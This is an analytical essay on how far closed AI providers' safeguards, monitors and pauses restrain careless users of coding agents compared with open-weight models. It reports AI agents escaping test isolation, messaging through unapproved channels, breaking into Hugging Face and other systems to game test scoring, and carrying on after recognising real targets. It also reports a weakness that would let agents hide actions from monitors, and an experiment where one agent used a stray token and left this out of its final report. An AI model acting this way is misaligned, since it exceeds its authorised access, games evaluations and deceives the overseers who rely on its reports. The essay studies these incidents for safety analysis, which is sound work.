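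Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar pauses. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It stopped cybersecurity tests in July and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A company that pauses alone can lose business. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. By the end of August, Anthropic was calling for a verifiable way for the industry to slow down together.

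| Measure in 2026 | Whom it restrained | Effect on an ordinary customer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and Astra for vetted users only | Customers | Refusal of some hacking requests, and of some harmless ones by mistake |
| Monitor on Astra-class models | Customers | Can pause the agent's task, or stop it in the API |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers | None on agents using existing models |
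| Suspension of Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July | All customers, after a government order | Cut-off until the user chose another model |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Its own training runs | None, apart from later releases |
| Anthropic's testing and training pauses | Its own tests and training, and outside testers | None, apart from later releases |
| Shutdown of the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's internal agents | None; OpenAI never meant to release it |

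### The providers' own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their research controls largely because their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the larger case, which arose from tests in July of how well several models could hack. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet, and it left out many of the safeguards that its customers' agents run under so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

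Some of the test tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on them bypassed their isolation, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and searched other companies' systems for answers. On 11 July they began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, then obtained limited private data and several sets of credentials.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the attack a day later. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

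OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the unapproved channel and gain internet access it should not have had. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not understand the extent of the problem. They had some of the faults fixed, and OpenAI restarted the hacking tests. The company already used monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

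Much of this amounts to reckless use by OpenAI. The first escape looks more like an honest mistake, because the company had tested the isolation beforehand and the agents defeated it through flaws that nobody knew about. But OpenAI then restarted the tests without understanding what had happened, which is harder to excuse.

Two outside organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message channel between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Judging by their recorded reasoning, their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for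 roughly 5%.

According to METR's introduction, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted, three people worked on the investigation at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment from OpenAI. Their agreement with the company did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its response, so OpenAI's claim that the protections on its products would have prevented the intrusion rests on its own tests.

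In one of those tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran in ChatGPT's own software with ChatGPT's standard instructions. Even if that figure is right, developers who use the API with their own agent program and instructions don't get this protection and would have to rely on the model's training and the checks on OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, at a total of three organisations. An outside partner ran the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic left it connected to the internet. Claude had been told it had no internet access, so it had some reason to treat the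 real systems as part of the exercise.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after its reasoning had identified the target as real. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, after wrongly concluding that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

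Six runs out of 141,006 is rare, about one in 23,500, but a single run affected 15 systems. The incidents went back to April, and Anthropic did not find them until late July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. A month later it blamed both, and named recklessness as one of two faults in the models. It also admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. Staff monitored some high-risk tests live, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. In a later assessment, it conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

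Anthropic's usage policy has no general rule on supervision, but the company then wrote something close to one for all organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It asked them to run hacking tests in a sandbox, normally without internet access. It also asked them to check the sandbox before each evaluation, tell the model exactly what is off limits, and monitor it continuously so that someone can end a run that strays. Anthropic is preparing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5.

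These practices do not apply to customers using models with the full safeguards, such as Fable 5. Anthropic says this is because its classifiers already block prohibited hacking by those models. That is reasonable as far as hacking is concerned, but the classifiers are not designed to stop an agent from deleting its owner's database.

Rai and The Free Press Journal both briefly mention another incident, in which an OpenAI model gained access to an Australian health system database. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, presumably including Google.

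### Central control and careless insiders

A defender of closed providers could say that these events show why companies should keep control of their models. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers in one evening. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, encrypted it and restricted its researchers' access to it. Nobody could withdraw or deactivate every copy of a model whose weights are public.

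Closed providers can stop a model, but that power is useful only after somebody notices a problem and decides to act. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in, and the victim had contained it by then. The quickest withdrawal, of Fable 5, followed a government order over a bypass. According to Anthropic, the bypass unlocked nothing that weaker models couldn't do.

The events also suggest that the least cautious use of frontier models took place inside the providers. No known accident with a customer's agent approaches the Hugging Face intrusion in scale. By OpenAI's account, customers' agents in July ran under more safeguards than the agents in OpenAI's tests.

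The comparison is somewhat unfair to the providers. They have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and they had told these agents to hack, whereas most customers' agents write code. They also run so many tests that a rare accident becomes likely even with careful staff. They searched their own records and published what they found, while a customer's accident usually becomes public only if the customer talks about it. So the incidents don't show that OpenAI's researchers are more careless than the average Codex user.

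They show that expertise does not guarantee caution. Both companies knew better than any customer what their agents could do, yet they relied on a single barrier, left a monitor switched off or read the records only afterwards. Imoto's habits were similar. A company that overlooks these risks in its own tests is less likely to insist that customers guard against them, although OpenAI drew on the intrusion when it designed Astra's safeguards.

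On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

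## What a provider adds over an open-weight model

Imoto could have run his overnight experiment without Anthropic. Someone with his laptop and habits can get a coding agent in four ways. He can use a provider's own agent program, as Imoto did with Claude Code, or another company's program that reaches the provider's model through the API, as PocketOS did with Cursor. He can also rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, or download one and run it on his own machine. A closed provider adds only the restraint he would lose by switching to an open-weight model.

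### Which restraints survive the move

| Restraint | Provider's own program | Provider's API, another program | Open model, rented host | Open model, own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompts | Yes, and the user can turn them off | Up to the program's maker | Up to the program's maker | Up to the program's maker |
| Automated reviewer | Yes, and the user can turn it off | Only if the program has one; OpenAI also monitors Astra-class models itself | Only if the program has one | Only if the program has one |
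| Usage policy | Yes, with no general rule on supervision | The same policy | The model's licence and the host's terms | The licence, if it restricts use at all |
| Monitoring and bans | Yes | Yes, with gaps for zero data retention and cloud resellers | Only by the host | None |
| Limits and prices | Subscription caps or a price per token | Price per token and rate limits | The host's prices and caps | Hardware and electricity |
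| Withdrawal | At once, for everyone | At once, for everyone | One host can stop, and others can carry on | Impossible |
| Trained caution | Yes | Yes, without the provider's standard instructions | Whatever the developer trained in | Whatever the developer trained in, until somebody retrains the model |

Prompts and reviewers are part of the agent program, so a user who changes only the model keeps them. Wu and colleagues, for example, ran one of Z.ai's models inside Claude Code when they tested reviewers.

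Shevlane argued that providers can no longer monitor use or ban accounts once a model's weights are public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions training a model to refuse some requests as one of the few safeguards that remain after release, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

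That weakness matters less for careless users than for malicious ones. Retraining a model takes effort, and Imoto would have had little reason to do it because the model would not have refused anything he asked for. He would probably use the model unchanged, with whatever caution its developer had trained into it, unless he happened to download an altered copy.

A company that hosts an open model can meter its customers' usage, watch their traffic and close their accounts, much as Anthropic does. But if one host bans a customer, the customer can rent the same weights from another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, lists versions of Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 that it accessed through the hosting companies Together and Fireworks.

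Switching to an open-weight model most clearly weakens the restraint of price. At the developers' advertised rates, one of AISI's long test runs cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If Imoto's $387 run was billed at Opus prices and used tokens in similar proportions, it would have cost about $209 with GLM-5.2 and a little over $5 with DeepSeek. A weaker model might need more tokens for the same work, so the real saving could be smaller. Still, the DeepSeek bill would be about 23 cents an hour, which gives little reason to stop an aimless run.

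Subscribers pay a fixed price, so they have less to gain from switching to an open-weight model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists Z.ai's coding plans at $12.60 to $112 a month, compared with $20 to $200 for Anthropic's.

An open-weight developer can also hold a model back before its release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company delayed publishing the weights while it completed safety work. By mid-October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 among the open-weight models, so the delay seems to have lasted two months at most, and Z.ai can no longer withdraw the model.

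### Agent programs for open models

Users who leave a closed provider can still get confirmation prompts. Qwen Code, the command-line agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, asks before file edits and shell commands by default, according to Qwen Code's *Approval modes*. Its plan mode only reads and analyses. Auto-edit mode changes files without asking but still asks about shell commands, and YOLO mode approves everything.

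A newer page, Qwen Code's *Approval Mode*, also describes an auto mode and advises users to keep YOLO for "trusted automation in controlled environments". But YOLO is easier to reach than Claude Code's bypass mode. Qwen Code users can switch to YOLO during a session by pressing Shift+Tab to cycle through the modes, whereas Claude Code users have to enable bypass mode when they start.

Qwen Code's sandbox is a separate option from YOLO mode. Its YOLO examples add the sandbox option for a test of destructive operations, which suggests but doesn't prove that YOLO mode alone leaves the agent unisolated. A user who turns on only YOLO mode should assume that nothing confines the agent.

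Qwen Code's auto mode closely resembles Anthropic's. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, it first approves edits inside the project, then approves a fixed list of read-only tools, and a classifier judges the remaining actions. Claude Code also approves project edits without review, which is why its reviewer missed many of the unauthorised changes in Ji and colleagues' tests. Qwen Code probably has the same gap.

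Other agent programs offer much the same choice. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, has a coding agent with Manual, Auto and YOLO modes. According to LangChain's *Approval modes*, the agent asks by default before it edits files, runs commands or makes web requests. OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, is also available, because Trębacz and colleagues published it as part of Codex's open-source code.

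The published code doesn't include the judging model, which in April was GPT-5.4 Thinking, a closed model. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted, so running the reviewer on an open model would probably give a somewhat higher miss rate.

The makers of these programs face the same commercial pressure. In May the Qwen Code team wrote that "everyone wants the agent to run to completion without babysitting" and pointed to Claude Code and Codex, which had just added commands that let an agent pursue a goal unattended. Qwen Code added a similar command in its release that week, with a second model to judge when the agent had finished.

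A new user of Qwen Code gets more questions than a new user of Claude Code, where the reviewer is now the default. An impatient user can turn the questions off about as quickly in either program.

### Licences and their enforcement

An open-weight model's licence takes the place of a usage policy. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. The best-known model families differ in where they put their rules.

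| Model family | Licence | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta), including Llama 4 | Meta's own community licence | Part of the licence |
| Gemma (Google) | Google's own terms | A separate policy that the model's description refers to |
| DeepSeek | Its own licence for the main models; the MIT licence, plus the base model's terms, for smaller versions trained on their output | Attached to DeepSeek's own licence |
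| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0, sometimes MIT | A separate policy that neither the licence nor the model's description mentions |

The licences of the strongest open models seem to be getting less restrictive. Epoch AI classes DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) as restricted in use, but it classes V3.2, released a year later, as unrestricted, along with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

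Chae and colleagues doubt that developers could enforce the rules that remain. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and many users never see a policy that isn't in the model's description. Apache and MIT licences also grant such broad rights that a separate policy can contradict them. Alibaba would struggle to hold a Qwen user to rules that aren't in the licence.

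Even a binding rule is of little use to a developer who can't see how people use the model. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models and found rules on use in 12.1% of those that had a licence. Existing software can detect that somebody is using such a model, but is much worse at detecting how. They suggest that developers rely partly on complaints from the public, and that hidden marks in a model's output could help trace it.

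For a careless user this difference in enforcement hardly matters. McDuff and colleagues also ran a tool that lets developers assemble a licence from standard clauses, and the clauses people chose most often forbade deception, breaking the law and spreading malware. Like most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, these clauses are about the user's purpose, so Imoto's side project would have broken none of them.

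### Four agents with the prompts off

Trained caution is the only restraint that still applies to a user in bypass mode in all four arrangements, so it matters whether closed models have more of it than open-weight ones. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) describes a small experiment that is the closest thing to a direct test. On 24 and 25 October, Dhuri ran four coding agents with their permission prompts off, inside a container with a simulated online service.

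His main interest was the rules file, a page of instructions that programmers leave in a project for agents to read. He ran each task with no file, with a rules file of about 300 words, and with a neutral file of similar length. He also built four kinds of temptation, each in five small projects:

- The service refuses a request, and an older route marked "do not use" would finish the job.
- The agent's access token doesn't work. A more powerful one lies in a file the task doesn't need, and the project documents a destructive administrator command.
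- Text that the agent reads tells it to send its token to another address.
- A file recommends an invented add-on, though the job doesn't need one.

Three agents faced these temptations, in 60 runs each. Gemini CLI, which ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at least part of the time, did only ordinary programming tasks because Dhuri's prepaid credit ran out. In two thirds of the runs on the first three temptations, a filter between the agent and the service blocked and recorded forbidden requests. Dhuri also meant to run those cases without the filter, but a mistake in his script prevented it.

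| Agent program and model | Runs with a forbidden request, filter on | Runs with a forbidden request, no filter | Runs that added the invented add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 of 30 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| OpenCode with a DeepSeek model | 5 of 30 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The filter stopped all eleven requests that OpenCode sent through it. Without the filter, the service itself rejected OpenCode's requests in three of the six runs. No agent destroyed any data, but Codex and OpenCode each gave away the token in one run.

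In 9 of its 15 runs on that temptation, OpenCode also used the more powerful token it had found, and in three of the nine its final message didn't mention this. The agent at PocketOS, Claude Opus 4.6, also used a stray token. In Dhuri's runs Claude Code never used the token, and twice it reported finding one and leaving it alone. A newer model or a different agent program could explain the difference from PocketOS.

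The DeepSeek agent pointed out the planted instruction in 13 of 15 runs, more often than Claude Code (11) or Codex (3), but it still sent the request in some of those runs. In one, it called the instruction suspicious but complied because the address was on the local machine.

Sixty runs per agent are too few for precise estimates. Claude Code's observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and the uncertainty is larger still because Dhuri reused the same twenty projects for every version of the instructions. Telling a 2% rate from a 5% rate would take roughly 600 independent runs per agent. Runs were also limited to 15 minutes, so the experiment leaves out problems that appear only after hours of running.

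Chance alone can't explain the gap between OpenCode's eleven runs and Claude Code's none. But Dhuri can't tell whether the model or the agent program caused it, and he doesn't know which DeepSeek model he was served because OpenCode didn't record it. One open model is also a poor guide to the others. The result is consistent with closed models being somewhat more cautious, but it doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

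Two of Dhuri's other results concern safeguards that no provider supplies. When a rules file told agents never to use a credential they hadn't been given, the token OpenCode found reached the service in none of five runs, compared with all five without the file. The filter contains no model and would have blocked the same requests from any agent. A careful user can set up both safeguards as easily around an open model as around Claude.

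Dhuri works alone and judged the results himself. He reports that he left real API keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them, and that OpenCode printed them all in one run. None of the agents used another company's key.

### How far open models lag

Any restraint a closed provider places on its customers matters only until someone can download an equally good model. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the best models by an average of four months since the start of the year. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on an index that combines many benchmarks, then found the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better.

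If catching up means scoring higher outright, the average lag grows to six months. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would put Epoch's four-month estimate nearer to eight months.

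AISI tested hacking skills in particular. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In simulated break-ins to whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse in the simulated break-ins. AISI concluded that the two models trailed closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It warned that this gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match the big jumps of April 2026.

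Later estimates are at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3's lag in cyber capability at six to seven months, as of mid-October. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in joint British and American tests, and Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive work.

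A careless user is more likely to want an agent that writes code than one that breaks into networks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Models small enough for a home computer are further behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they trailed frontier models by a year or less.

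### What the lag is worth

The PocketOS deletion gives a rough idea of the lag's value. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, the deletion happened in April, and a comparable open model, at least on AISI's short tasks, arrived in June. Anthropic could have delayed careless users' unattended work at that level until June by keeping them away from Opus 4.6, but it sold them the model from the first day, so they had it four months before an open equivalent was available.

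The protection is therefore the time by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones, multiplied by the share of careless use that the provider prevents. If a provider stopped one careless run in ten, a four-month lag would give about 12 days of protection, averaged over all careless runs. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but even a generous guess would give much less than four months.

Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones offers almost no protection against a single bad command, such as one that deletes a database, because models that people could download years ago can write it. The lag matters mainly for long unattended runs, which weaker models are less able to sustain.

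### Whether a restrained user would switch

Step three of the argument under test is that providers' restraints bind incautious users, and a few do. Claude Code's automated reviewer covers people who never change their settings, even if they pay little attention. Weekly caps stop any agent that reaches them, and OpenAI's monitor can halt an Astra-class agent whatever program it runs in. But the argument is about people who switch off permission prompts, and they avoid most of the other restraints.

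Step four is that these users therefore run weaker models or supervise their agents more. Neither is true of a user in bypass mode, because he already has the strongest model on sale and no permission prompts to answer. Switching to an open model would lower his bill but give him little extra freedom.

Users who run into a restraint also have easier ways around it than switching to an open model. They can change a setting, pick a smaller model that the company's monitor doesn't cover, or move to another closed provider, as OpenAI has encouraged Anthropic's customers to do. Open models would matter more if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all imposed the same restraint.

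People turn to open models when they have a reason. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July intrusion. This shows that a capable organisation can put an open model to work at short notice, but an expert security team in an emergency is a poor guide to what a programmer who wants to leave an agent running overnight would do.

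I have no data on this, but my best guess is that few careless users would leave for an open-weight model over a moderate restraint. They turn off permission prompts to avoid interruptions, so an automated reviewer or a sandbox that seldom interrupts gives them most of what they want. Learning a new program and accepting a somewhat weaker model is more trouble than putting up with an occasional block. Heavy users whom a restraint stops every night are the most likely to leave, and they may also account for much of the risk.

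Providers have data that would test this guess. Anthropic made auto mode the default for subscribers in August and for API customers later, so it could compare how often the two groups used bypass mode in the weeks between the two changes. OpenAI could count how often, after its monitor pauses a task, people approve the action, give up, or start again with a smaller model within the hour.

Switching to open models is harder to observe from inside one company. Companies that host open models could check whether their coding traffic rose during the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 in June. Makers of programs that work with many models, such as OpenCode, could get better evidence because, with users' consent, they could see whether a person changes models right after a refusal or a cap.

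A trial would give the clearest answer. A provider could remove bypass mode for a random sample of the customers who use it outside a container and leave it in place for the rest. After three months, it would know how many had accepted the reviewer and how many had cancelled, and it could ask those who cancelled where they went. Comparing serious accidents between the two groups would require far more customers, because such accidents are rare, and the provider would also have to ask the customers who left about theirs.
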